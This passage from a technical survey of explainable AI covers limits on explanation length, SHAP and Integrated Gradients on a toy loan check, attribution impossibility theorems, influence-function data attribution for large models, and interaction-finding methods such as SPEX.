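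For a short answer, the bound places almost no constraint on the explanation. Choosing between "will sell" and "will not sell" takes one bit, and picking a word from a list of 100,000 takes about 17. The constant *c* is negative and includes the length of the program that interprets the explanation, which is certainly more than 17 bits. The inequality therefore holds even for an explanation with no characters, so it sets no practical limit on explaining a loan decision. The interpreting program can also contain any amount of background knowledge, as long as the program is the same for every model, and adding more knowledge weakens the bound.

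Suzuki and Wang point out that the theorem also covers a model's internal workings if one counts all its internal values as part of the output. A complete record of those values could be very complex even for a one-word answer, but few applicants would want that record.

In the theorem, an explanation is "faithful" if it reproduces the model's probabilities, whether or not it says why the model has them. In the paper's appendix, Suzuki and Wang describe a task whose only answer is a long string without any pattern, to show that an answer can be complex even when an ideal model predicts it with certainty. A completely faithful explanation of a perfect model would in effect have to spell out the whole string. "The model has memorised this string and always returns it" is much shorter and explains well why the model gives that answer, but it isn't completely faithful because nobody could reproduce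 the string from it.

Nobody knows how far complexity exceeds surprise in real tasks. Suzuki and Wang accept that there is little hope of calculating their measure of complexity in practice. They hypothesize that language is complex in this sense, on the grounds that no program wrote good text before large language models.

The paper also leaves open how long an explanation must be if it is allowed to be slightly wrong. This question matters most in practice, since Jacovi and Goldberg had already abandoned strict faithfulness. The theorem ignores computing time, so it doesn't show how hard it is to find a good explanation, even if a short one exists.

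### Simpler functions and their errors

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) also uses Kolmogorov complexity, but treats an explanation as a function that imitates the model, like a surrogate. Its central theorem is that an explanation significantly simpler than the model must give a different output for at least one input. The proof formalizes the reasoning behind Rudin's claim about surrogates. If the explanation and the model agreed on every input, they would be the same function, and the same shortest program would compute both.

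The theorem doesn't show where or how often the explanation is wrong, so a surrogate that failed on one input in a trillion would satisfy it. Rao's limit also depends on the particular model, and a developer could avoid it by finding a simpler model that performs equally well. Suzuki and Wang's limit applies whichever model the developer chooses, because it depends on the task.

Some of Rao's more ambitious results are wrong as stated. According to one, any explanation of a function with random yes/no outputs must be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs if it is even slightly shorter than the full table of outputs. But an explanation that lists the outputs for 99% of the inputs and guesses the rest is wrong on at most 1%. Rao's proof works only for explanations shorter than about 18% of the table. Another theorem gives a minimum error for imitating any function whose output changes at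 a limited rate. But a function that always gives the same output meets this condition, and a few words can describe it without error.

Rao is right that the best local explanation is never less accurate than the best global one of the same complexity, because it has fewer inputs to cover. Rao also claims that local explanations can stay very short as the required accuracy increases. To prove this, Rao divides the area around an input into small regions and gives each its own output, but doesn't count the list of regions and outputs as part of the explanation's length.

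### The argument from expert systems

In *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Cheng (2026) argues by contradiction that no one can fully explain a large language model (LLM). A full explanation would provide a set of readable rules that described the model's behaviour on every input. These rules would be equivalent to an expert system, a rule-based program like MYCIN. But 40 years of experience have shown that expert systems are weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that the rules cannot exist.

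Explaining a system does not require being able to replace it, but the argument that size alone rules out explanation treats the two as the same. A physiologist can explain how a heart pumps blood without being able to build a substitute for it. Similarly, a lender can explain why a model rejected one application without having a set of rules that could process the next million.

The contradiction doesn't follow even if a full explanation must be a complete set of rules. Hand-written expert systems were weak, but that doesn't show that every possible set of rules is weak. Yampolskiy observes that one could in principle convert any neural network into a large tree of "if" statements, which people could read but not understand. Such a tree would be exactly as capable as the network.

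Cheng partly concedes this when retelling the story of Cook Ding, a butcher whose every cut depends on the angle of his wrist, the gap between the bones and much else. Cheng writes that a thick enough manual could "in theory" cover every case, although nobody could write it in practice. Cheng later calls such a manual impossible in principle, arguing that the variables continuously affect one another while rules are discrete. But scientists routinely describe such variables with equations. Computers also store each number in a language model with a limited number of digits, so a discrete description of the model already exists.

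The argument becomes more plausible if the rules must be short enough for a person to follow. Even then, it shows at most that such rules don't cover everything a language model can do, and some of the model's valuable abilities could still be explainable. Cheng accepts that local and approximate explanations are useful for science and safety.

### Parameter count and complexity

A more general reply to the arguments from size is that a parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a model is to explain, as with the linear model of a billion features. It doesn't measure Kolmogorov complexity either. Before training, a network's parameters usually come from a program that generates random-looking numbers from one starting value, so a short piece of code can specify a trillion of them. Training then changes the parameters in ways that depend on the data, and nobody knows how short a description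 of the result could be.

Pruning gives another reason to doubt that the number of parameters alone rules out explanation. Researchers prune a network by removing parameters and checking whether it still performs as well. Sarkar describes the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2018. According to this hypothesis, a large untrained network is likely to contain a much smaller one that could match its performance after training on its own. If so, many of the parameters may help training find a solution without being part of it. Sarkar reports that researchers were still debating pruning when he wrote. A smaller network is also not necessarily understandable. Removing 90% of a trillion parameters would still leave 100 billion, with no clearer meanings than before.

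Physics has well-known cases of simple laws for systems with very many parts. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but at ordinary pressures a short equation describes it closely:

*pV* = *nRT*

The ideal gas law, *pV* = *nRT*, relates the pressure *p*, the volume *V* and the temperature *T* of a gas, where *n* is the amount of gas and *R* is a constant, and people can use it without knowing where any molecule is. Sarkar makes the same point with the equations for fluid flow, which ignore the particles that make up fluids. He also gives an example of a system that has very few parts but is hard to predict. Three bodies that attract one another by gravity obey simple, exactly known equations, yet no general formula gives their later positions.

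The gas law is simple because the molecules are nearly interchangeable and because it describes only their combined effect, so it can't predict the path of one molecule. The parameters of a trained network are not interchangeable, and a small number of them may decide a particular output. The three questions of explainable AI are about single predictions, which makes them more like questions about one molecule than about the pressure. The comparison with gases refutes the claim that a system with enough parts can have no short explanation, but it doesn't show that a trillion-parameter model has one. To show that, researchers have to explain a particular behaviour and test whether the explanation correctly predicts what the model does with new inputs.

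## Dividing credit for a prediction among inputs and training examples

A popular way to explain a single prediction is an attribution, a set of scores that divides credit for the output among features of the input, such as the two records in the lender's check, or among the training examples. Both kinds of attribution turn the workings of a large model into a ranked list that anyone can read, but how much the list reveals about the model depends on what the scores mean.

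### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, takes its scores from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Imagine that the members arrive one at a time, and credit each with the change in winnings on arrival. A member's share is the average of this change over every possible order of arrival. In SHAP, the features are the members and the model's output is the winnings. The score of feature *i* among *n* features is

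φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum covers every set *S* of features that excludes *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in the set. *v*(*S*) is the output when only the features in *S* have their actual values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

Most models cannot run with features missing, so the absent features need substitute values. These come from a baseline, a reference input or set of inputs with which the method compares the actual one. For the applicant with *A* = *B* = 1, suppose that the baseline is (0, 0), no loan on either record:

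| Records with their actual values | Input to the check | Output |
|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) | 0 |
| *A* only | (1, 0) | 1 |
| *B* only | (0, 1) | 1 |
| both | (1, 1) | 0 |

*A* raises the output from 0 to 1 if it arrives first and lowers the output from 1 to 0 if it arrives second. The two orders count equally, so *A*'s score is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, and *B*'s score is 0 for the same reason. Yet changing either record would get the application flagged.

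Calculating the scores exactly requires the model's output for every set of features. A model's n features form 2ⁿ possible sets, about a million for 20 features and far too many to compute for a prompt of 1,000 words. SHAP software therefore usually estimates the scores from a sample of sets, or uses shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues also proposed in 2017, doesn't need the sets. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and adds up each feature's effect along the way. The effect at each point is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one feature changes and the others stay the same. For an input *x* and a baseline *x*′, the score of feature *i* is

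IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ (*x*′ + *t*(*x* − *x*′)) d*t*

where *t* goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, software averages the gradient over a limited number of points on the line.

For the applicant and the baseline (0, 0), the line consists of the points (*t*, *t*). The gradient of *A* + *B* − 2*AB* with respect to *A* is 1 − 2*B*, which is 1 − 2*t* on this line. Its positive values on the first half of the line cancel its negative values on the second, so the integral is 0. Both records again get a score of 0.

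The line passes through inputs that no applicant could have, such as half a loan on each record. The formula and the small network that compute the lender's check agree on all four real cases, but at this midpoint the formula gives 0.5 and the network gives 1. With the midpoint as the baseline, each record would get −0.25 for the formula but −0.5 for the network, although the two treat every applicant identically. Sundararajan and colleagues adopted an axiom that functionally equivalent networks must get identical scores, but, as *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* explains, it applies only to networks whose outputs are equal for all inputs, including impossible ones.

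### Completeness, linearity and the choice of baseline

SHAP and Integrated Gradients also both satisfy the axioms of completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the output for the actual input and the average output for the baseline. Linearity means that if a model's output is a weighted sum of two other models' outputs, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.

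The check gives 0 for both the applicant and the baseline, so completeness requires the scores to add up to 0. The two records play identical parts in the check, so each gets a score of 0. The baseline acts as what Miller called the foil, which means the scores answer the question "why did this applicant get a different result from someone with no loans?" Her result was the same, so zeros are a reasonable answer.

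Now let the baseline be all four combinations, equally weighted. On average, the check outputs 0.5. Giving *A* alone its actual value leaves the average at 0.5, because the check flags half of the applications with *A* = 1, and the same is true of *B*. With both actual values, the output is 0. The Shapley score of *A* is therefore

½ × (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ × (0 − 0.5) = −0.25

The score of *B* is also −0.25, and the two scores add up to the drop from 0.5 to 0. Integrated Gradients, averaged over the same four baselines, gives the same scores.

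These scores are more useful than the zeros. They are negative, which correctly reflects that each record, given the other, keeps the application from being flagged. But subtracting them gives wrong predictions about the effect of a change. Subtracting the score of *A* suggests an output of 0.25 if that record changes, and subtracting both scores suggests 0.5 if both records change. The true outputs are 1 and 0, respectively. Two separate scores cannot describe a joint effect, so some methods also give scores to groups of features.

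### Why the scores don't show how the output would change

This problem is not peculiar to the lender's check. Suppose that a model of credit risk uses only the number of credit cards a person has. The applicant has five, and the baseline consists equally of people with none and people with ten. The model could be either of these:

| Number of cards | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
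| Risk in the first model | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Risk in the second model | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |

By completeness, the score for having five cards is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 in both models. A sixth card would raise the risk in the first model and lower it in the second, but nobody could tell from the score whether the risk would rise or fall.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, turned this problem into a theorem about hypothesis tests. A user wants to know how the output responds when a feature changes by up to a certain amount, and has two hypotheses, for example that it rises and that it doesn't. A test is any rule, possibly a random one, for choosing between them on the basis of the scores. Its sensitivity is the chance that it detects a rise when there is one. Its specificity is the chance that it reports no rise when there is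 none. Both are worst-case figures, calculated for the model on which the test does worst. For every complete and linear attribution method, and every test,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "it rises" gives 1 + 0. No test based on the scores can guarantee a sum above 1.

The theorem assumes that the possible models are varied enough to behave one way near the input and any of several ways elsewhere, like the two models of credit risk. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes inputs outside the range of changes the user cares about. Completeness ties the scores to the output at those distant inputs, so models that behave differently nearby can have the same scores. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because one can build a model with many features by adding simpler ones.

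Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a worst-case result doesn't prove that the scores are uninformative for the networks people train. They used a range of thresholds to turn the attribution scores into yes/no answers, and compared these with how trained networks responded. They then plotted the share of real effects detected against the share of false alarms. Guessing gives a diagonal line on this plot, and the curves for SHAP and Integrated Gradients often ran close to it. They reported the curves without a summary number, so it is hard to say how much worse the methods were on some datasets than on others.

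Their remedy is to choose a specific question and then run the model repeatedly on changed inputs. Testing whether changing the form alone would get this application flagged takes one run of the lender's model. Questions about a whole range of changes take many more runs, which require little compute for a lender's model but a lot for a very large language model. This method directly tests the conditions under which a prediction would change, but it does not produce an all-purpose list of reasons. The user also has to know which changes matter, and finding one that would reverse the prediction is a separate search problem.

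The theorem does not cover models that are too simple to behave differently near the input and far from it. For example, Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, simulated credit scores with a linear formula:

Score = 850 + 2.5 × History − 15 × Inquiries − 4 × Delinquencies − 100 × Utilization

The average applicant in the simulation has five inquiries. An applicant with eight gets a SHAP score of −15 × (8 − 5) = −45 for that feature. Anyone who knows the formula is linear can conclude that one fewer inquiry would add 15 points.

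The theorem also does not cover infinitesimal changes, whose effect the plain gradient measures exactly. For the applicant in the lender's check, the gradient is −1 for each record, which correctly suggests that removing either loan would raise the output by 1. In a more complicated model, the gradient at one point may be a poor guide to larger changes. Finally, the theorem does not cover methods that do not satisfy the two axioms, such as the plain gradient and LIME. These methods may still fail, so each needs testing on the task at hand.

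### Disagreement on language models

Researchers noticed that attribution methods disagree before applying them to chatbots. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that when Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four benchmarks, the median correlation between the methods' rankings was below 0.5. Identical rankings have a correlation of 1, and unrelated ones about 0.

Language models make the choice of method harder. Their features are words or pieces of words, called tokens, and it isn't obvious what should stand in for a missing token. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examined six methods on two text classifiers based on BERT, an older kind of language model. It argues that some methods systematically favour particular words or positions, and that the bias can depend on the method, the type of model and even the random numbers used in training. Its tests included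 artificial sequences of full stops and commas, where such preferences are easy to see. A user who sees only a word's high score can't tell whether the word mattered to the model or the method tends to favour words in that position.

Attributions are also harder to interpret for chatbots, because the words a chatbot has already written become part of its input. Suppose a chatbot replies, "We declined the application because the register lists a loan." An attribution for the word "because" may give most of the credit to "declined", which the chatbot itself wrote. This does not show what in the prompt led to the refusal, and *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) calls the mistake of thinking it does the "self-attribution fallacy".

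The same paper found that Integrated Gradients can violate its own axiom on a mixture-of-experts model, the design that Mistral Large 4 uses. As the input moves from the baseline to the actual text, the routing component switches between blocks of parameters. The output can jump at each switch, and gradients don't capture these jumps, so the sum of the scores differed from the required total by a large and unstable amount. Holding the routing fixed reduced the error substantially, but the resulting scores describe a model that can't switch blocks as the original does.

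Some methods do pass tests on language models. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) studied 60 language model failures by asking why the model chose a wrong token over a specified alternative, the kind of contrastive question Miller recommends. It compared the plain gradient with two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit back from the output one layer at a time. Altering the tokens that either version ranked highest corrected every failure, usually after about two tokens. The gradient spread credit more widely, and altering its top-ranked tokens didn't correct some of the failures. This is good evidence that the tokens ranked highest by relevance propagation mattered to those 60 outputs, although the two versions are closely related and could share the same errors.

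Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. SHAP gives the applicant's records 0 with one baseline and −0.25 with another, and both calculations are correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that disagreement is informative only between methods that explain the same output, use the same baseline and remove features in the same way. Comparisons often ignore these conditions, and high disagreement rates therefore overstate how often a method is wrong about the model.

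Explanations can also differ because the models differ. *Signal or noise?* compared networks that read electrocardiograms. The networks learned the same task from the same data and performed well, but when training started from different random numbers, their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. Li trained five kinds of model on the simulated credit scores, and all had low error. In the true formula, utilization matters slightly more than delinquencies, but SHAP reversed that order for two of the five. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) offers a proof of why this happens when features are strongly correlated. Equally good models can then rely on different features, so a single ranking for all of them must either be wrong for some models or leave some features unranked. This is a problem for a scientist who wants to learn which features matter in the world, but less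 of one for an applicant who wants to understand the one model that scored her.

A related criticism is that attributions give credit to irrelevant features. Suppose a lender's model estimates people's savings by subtracting a random temporary deposit from their bank balance. The deposit's size has no statistical association with savings, but the model needs it to correct the balance. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients all give credit to such features. The credit is faithful to the model, which does use the deposit, but anyone who concludes that large deposits are a sign of wealth will be wrong.

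Before choosing a method, a user should therefore decide which output to explain, what baseline to compare it with, and which changes matter. If only a few changes are possible, running the model on each is simpler and more reliable than any attribution. For a long text, attribution is useful for shortlisting words. The user can then delete or replace the highest-ranked ones, one at a time and together, and see whether the output changes. Anyone who reports the scores should also report the baseline, because the scores have no definite meaning without it.

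### Credit for training examples

Training data attribution concerns how training examples shaped the model. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) states the basic question as how a prediction would change if a particular training example were altered or removed. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model without the example. Doing this for every example would take millions of training runs, so researchers use an influence function, a formula that estimates the effect from the model they already have.

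Suppose, for example, that a very small model predicts how many days late a payment will be by averaging five past delays of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 days. It predicts 4 days. Without the 10-day delay, it would predict 2.5, a change of −1.5. The influence function instead calculates how fast the average would change if that delay counted very slightly less, and extends that rate to full removal, which gives an estimate of (4 − 10)/5 = −1.2. With thousands of past delays instead of five, the estimate and the true change would be almost equal.

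For a neural network, the influence of a training example *z* on a query *q* is

*I*(*z*, *q*) = ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

*L* is the loss, a measure of the model's error. ∇*L*(*z*) lists how the loss on the training example *z* would change with each parameter. *H*, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves around the current parameters, and so how much shifting them would raise the loss on the other examples. *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*) is the direction in which the parameters would shift if *z* counted slightly less. Multiplying by ∇*L*(*q*) converts this shift into a change in the loss on the query *q*. A positive result means the model would do worse on the query without the example.

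*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that neural networks usually violate the assumptions behind this formula. The formula requires training to have reached a true minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier. It also requires *H* to have an inverse, but *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution* (2026) notes that *H* has none in neural networks. That paper's method avoids the inverse by averaging over many nearby parameter settings, and has been applied to models with about 3 billion parameters.

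### Approximations and scale

Even when *H* has an inverse, nobody can calculate it for a large model, because *H* has one entry for every pair of parameters, or 10¹⁸ entries for a billion parameters. The simplest approximation leaves *H* out and measures how similar the two gradients are. K-FAC, a more accurate one, treats each layer separately and replaces that layer's part of *H* with a combination of two much smaller matrices. Other methods, such as TRAK and TrackStar, use random projections to compress each gradient into a list of numbers short enough to store for every training example.

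These shortcuts have made it possible to study much larger models. According to the AI developer Anthropic, influence functions had been limited to models with at most hundreds of millions of parameters until 2023, when it used a version of K-FAC to apply them to models with up to 52 billion. It found that in larger models, influential examples tended to share more abstract patterns with the query. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, presented in 2025, searched a complete training corpus of more than 160 billion tokens for the examples that influenced an 8-billion-parameter model. The largest attempt published by early 2026 appears to be *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026). It compressed the gradients further and applied its method to Apertus-70B, with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million training examples, but Mistral Large 4 has 15 times as many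 parameters.

Running a method on a large model does not show that its estimates are accurate. Li and colleagues rated their own method's accuracy only "fair". They could compare its estimates with the results of actually retraining GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, and the correlation was about 0.3 at best.

### Comparing the estimates with retraining

The best match so far between predicted and actual losses comes from Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*. They calculated the influence function exactly, by tracing how a small change in the weight of each example would carry through every step of training. To test the predictions, they removed random 1% subsets of the training data and retrained. For a small image classifier, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, against 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with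 about 2 billion parameters that they fine-tuned on a set of instructions, the correlation was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than guessing.

Part of the improvement comes from predicting something different. Training involves chance, such as the order of the examples, so the same data can produce different models. Most methods predict how an average new model would behave without an example. Ilyas and Engstrom kept the starting parameters and the order fixed, so that only the data could make a difference, and predicted how that particular model would have turned out. This is closer to what an applicant wants to know about the model used to judge her. However, the calculation takes a lot of computation because it has to go back through the whole training run. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that one such calculation predicts the effect of removing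 any subset of the data, but only for one query. The method also requires training to be smooth, so that small changes in the weights of examples have steady effects, and many standard training procedures are not smooth.

Predicting the effect of removing random data is also a different task from finding the documents that taught a model a particular fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested the latter by teaching made-up facts to Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters, so they knew exactly which documents were responsible. When each fact appeared in one document, TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. When each appeared in 50 differently worded documents, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them. The success rate of EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that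 imitated the wording of the query reduced TRAK's figure to nearly zero. A simple search for shared words did well throughout, partly because the made-up facts contained distinctive names.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the loss. With the usual loss, each token's gradient is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the model's probability for that token. If the model has learned a fact so well that *p* = 0.99, the token that states the fact contributes only a hundredth of what it would with their alternative, the negative log-odds loss. Averaging over the whole document weakens its contribution further. One test used a simple gradient method, with 50 documents per fact and misleading documents added. Changing the loss and counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents found from 1% to 100%. On a separate benchmark, the new loss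 also improved the results of retraining by up to 4.9 times. This suggests that some of the field's poor results come from correctable details of the methods.

If 50 documents state the same fact, removing any one of them may change nothing. Even an accurate estimate of that document's influence would then be close to zero, yet the 50 together may be the model's only source for the fact. Separate scores for the documents cannot describe this interaction among training examples.

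Sindlinger and colleagues tested what such scores detect in models trained on ordinary text. They trained GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that contained a given grammatical construction or stated a given fact. For queries that only the model trained with those sentences got right, they measured what share of the ten most influential sentences were among the removed ones. For "there are few cars" and similar constructions, the best method reached 86%. For reflexives, as in "the boy hurt himself", it reached 30%, although many of the other sentences were indirectly relevant. For facts, it reached 35% on one corpus and 26% on Wikipedia.

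The low figures for facts are partly due to how models learn them. Removing the relevant sentences from Wikipedia reduced accuracy on facts that the corpus supported only from 20.5% to 17.3%. In the cases the researchers could attribute to those sentences, about two-thirds of the most influential sentences, as ranked by K-FAC, mentioned only one of the two things the fact connected, such as Paris without France. A model may choose "Paris" partly because the word is common, and a sentence that never mentions France can make that choice more likely.

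Smaller interventions give mixed evidence. *DATE-LM* (2025) planted false statements in training data, such as by replacing "Italy" with "Canada". After retraining without the ten highest-ranked examples for each subject, the model repeated the false claims less often than after retraining without examples chosen by simpler methods. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compared 12 methods and found that they agreed closely only when they defined similarity in the same way, such as by gradients or by shared words.

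Retraining can settle a particular dispute, but it takes a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used about 5,700 hours on GPUs, the chips used for training, to check its attributions by retraining. Attribution is also harder for chatbots because they are trained in stages, first on a huge body of general text and then on smaller sets of examples. According to Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), existing influence functions could not trace a model's answer back through the later stages to the general text, from which the model acquired most of its knowledge.

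## Finding the combinations of inputs that act together

An attribution gives each feature its own score, so it can miss effects that features have only in combination, as the two records do in the lender's check. Some methods therefore also score sets of features, but a text of 1,000 words contains 499,500 pairs of words, about 166 million triples and more than 8 trillion sets of five. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) report in *SPEX* that methods that scored every set up to a given size could handle only about 20 features.

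One example is a review that says "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately credit the model's positive verdict to both "never" and "fails", as if each were praise. But the two words are favourable only as a pair, so hiding "never" from the model changes its verdict to negative.

### One term for every set

Hiding a feature in this way is called masking. The software replaces the feature with a neutral placeholder and runs the model on the result. An input with *n* features has 2ⁿ masked versions, counting the original. Any function of these versions, however complicated, equals a sum with one term for each set of features. This is the Fourier form:

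*f*(*m*) = Σ *F*(*S*) × (−1)^(number of features in *S* that *m* keeps)

The sum covers every set *S*, including the empty one, and the mask *m* keeps some features and hides the rest. *F*(*S*) is a fixed number that gives the strength of the term. It is the average, over all masks, of the output for each mask multiplied by the term's sign for that mask.

In the lender's check, if the placeholder is 0, a kept record is 1 and a masked record is 0. The output is 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1).

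| Set | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| empty set | (0 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 | ½ |
| *A* | (0 − 1 + 1 − 0)/4 | 0 |
| *B* | (0 + 1 − 1 − 0)/4 | 0 |
| *A* and *B* | (0 − 1 − 1 + 0)/4 | −½ |

The whole check is therefore

*f* = ½ − ½(−1)^(*A*+*B*)

A constant and one interaction describe it fully in the Fourier form. The original formula, *A* + *B* − 2*AB*, needs three terms because it uses what I will call the AND form, in which a term counts only if every feature in its set is present. The check that flags an odd number of yeses among 1,000 records has two terms in the Fourier form but 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1 in the AND form.

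 The reverse also happens. A rule that flags applications with a loan on both records is the single AND term *AB*, but it has four Fourier terms:

*AB* = ¼ − ¼(−1)^*A* − ¼(−1)^*B* + ¼(−1)^(*A*+*B*)

### The claim that few terms matter

Rewriting a model in either form replaces 2ⁿ outputs with 2ⁿ strengths, so it helps only if most of the strengths are close to zero, a property researchers call sparsity.

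Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, proved that a model is sparse in the AND form under three conditions:

1. Sets above a certain size have no effect of their own.
2. On average, the model becomes more confident as more of the input is visible.
3. Its confidence does not collapse when part of the input is missing. With *m*′ features visible instead of *m*, the average gain in confidence over a fully masked input must be at least (*m*′/*m*)^*p* times as large.

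If *p* = 1, for example, half the words must give at least half the gain. In the language models tested, *p* was between about 0.9 and 1.5. Under these conditions, the number of important terms grows roughly as a power of *n*, far more slowly than the number of sets. The limit becomes much looser if positive and negative terms nearly cancel out.

The lender's check breaks the second condition because its output rises from 0 to 1 when one record becomes visible and falls back to 0 when both are. Ren and colleagues name odd-or-even tasks like this as exceptions. But these tasks have only two Fourier terms, so a model can break the conditions and still have a short description.

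They also counted terms in three language models with up to 7 billion parameters, using 10 words from each of 1,000 sentences. Of the 1,024 possible terms per sentence, about 30 to 50 were at least 5% as strong as the strongest. The second condition held for 85% to 90% of the sentences. The other sentences had a larger number of important terms, about 43 to 80, but this was still a small share of the 1,024.

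Newer models give similar results. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, tested image models and language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They added OR terms, which count if at least one feature in the set is present, because a rule like "any of these patches is blue sky" would otherwise need very many AND terms. On average, 10 to 79 of about 2,000 terms mattered, depending on the model. The strongest 100 terms reproduced the outputs for all masked versions almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), and larger models did not need noticeably more terms.

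This is good evidence of sparsity among 10 words or phrases, but weak evidence of sparsity among 1,000. The procedure also favours short descriptions. Many combinations of AND and OR terms fit the same outputs, and the software looks for one with the smallest total strength. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024), an earlier paper from the same line of research, justifies this choice by Occam's razor, but it assumes rather than shows that the simplest explanation of a model is usually the most faithful. Zhang and colleagues replaced the three conditions with two, that average confidence rises and that it rises smoothly. They still had to measure how far the terms cancel out, because they could not derive it. They acknowledge that their terms are not fully equivalent to the function the model computes.

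### How SPEX searches without trying every set

Researchers can run the model on all 1,024 masked versions of a 10-word input, but they can't do this for 1,000 words. Kang and colleagues therefore designed SPEX to find the strong Fourier terms from a small selection of masks. It works in five steps.

1. The software draws eight random sets of features and combines them in every possible way, which gives 2⁸ = 256 masks. These are too few to separate all the terms. The terms fall into 256 groups, and the outputs reveal only the total for each group. If few terms are strong, however, many groups will contain just one strong term.
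2. To identify the set behind that term, the software repeats the 256 masks with certain features switched, from kept to hidden or the reverse. A term changes sign if the switch affects an odd number of its features. Suppose that the strong term belongs to "never" and "fails". Switching "never" reverses its sign, but switching both words, or only "acting", does not. Testing the words one by one would take 1,000 repetitions. SPEX instead chooses the switches with a BCH code, a kind of error-correcting code from digital communications, and needs only about 50.
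3. The model runs on every mask. These runs do not depend on each other, so they can take place in parallel.
4. A standard decoder works out each set from its pattern of sign changes, even if weaker terms have corrupted part of the pattern. The software estimates the term's strength, subtracts it from the other totals and searches again. It uses three independent collections of masks, so two strong terms that share a group in one collection will probably be in different groups in another.
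5. The sum of the terms found becomes a surrogate for the model on this one input.

The number of model runs, or queries, is approximately

*C* × 2^*b* × *t* × log₂ *n*

where *C* is the number of collections, *b* the number of random sets in each, *t* roughly the largest set the decoder can identify, and *n* the number of features. With *C* = 3, *b* = 8, *t* = 5 and *n* = 1,000, this gives 3 × 256 × 5 × 9.97, or about 38,000. The actual figure for this length is 43,008, because the codes come in fixed sizes. Doubling the length of the text adds only about 3,840 queries.

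### Tests on reviews and questions

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three datasets. For film reviews, the model was DistilBERT, a small classifier, and the features were words. For DROP and HotpotQA, the model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with about 3 billion parameters. DROP's questions require counting, adding or sorting facts in a passage, and the features were words. HotpotQA's questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the features were sentences. The table gives the R² between the surrogate's predictions and the model's outputs on random masks, along with the best R² among methods that score features separately.

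| Dataset | Features per input | SPEX | Best separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Film reviews | 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Interactions clearly matter in all three tasks, but SPEX misses a lot on long inputs. It found an average of 82 terms for the longest reviews, compared with 370 for the shortest. The model may still use as many combinations on long texts, because the surrogate left 29% of the variation unexplained for the longest reviews, and some of that may come from many weak terms that SPEX cannot separate. Kang and colleagues say that the method can fail if the model is not sparse.

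People also marked the sentences needed for each answer in HotpotQA. SPEX recovered more of these sentences than two other interaction methods did. In one case with 128 sentences, its strongest three-sentence interaction was exactly the three people had marked. This agreement shows that the result is plausible, though a model could reach the right answer in a different way.

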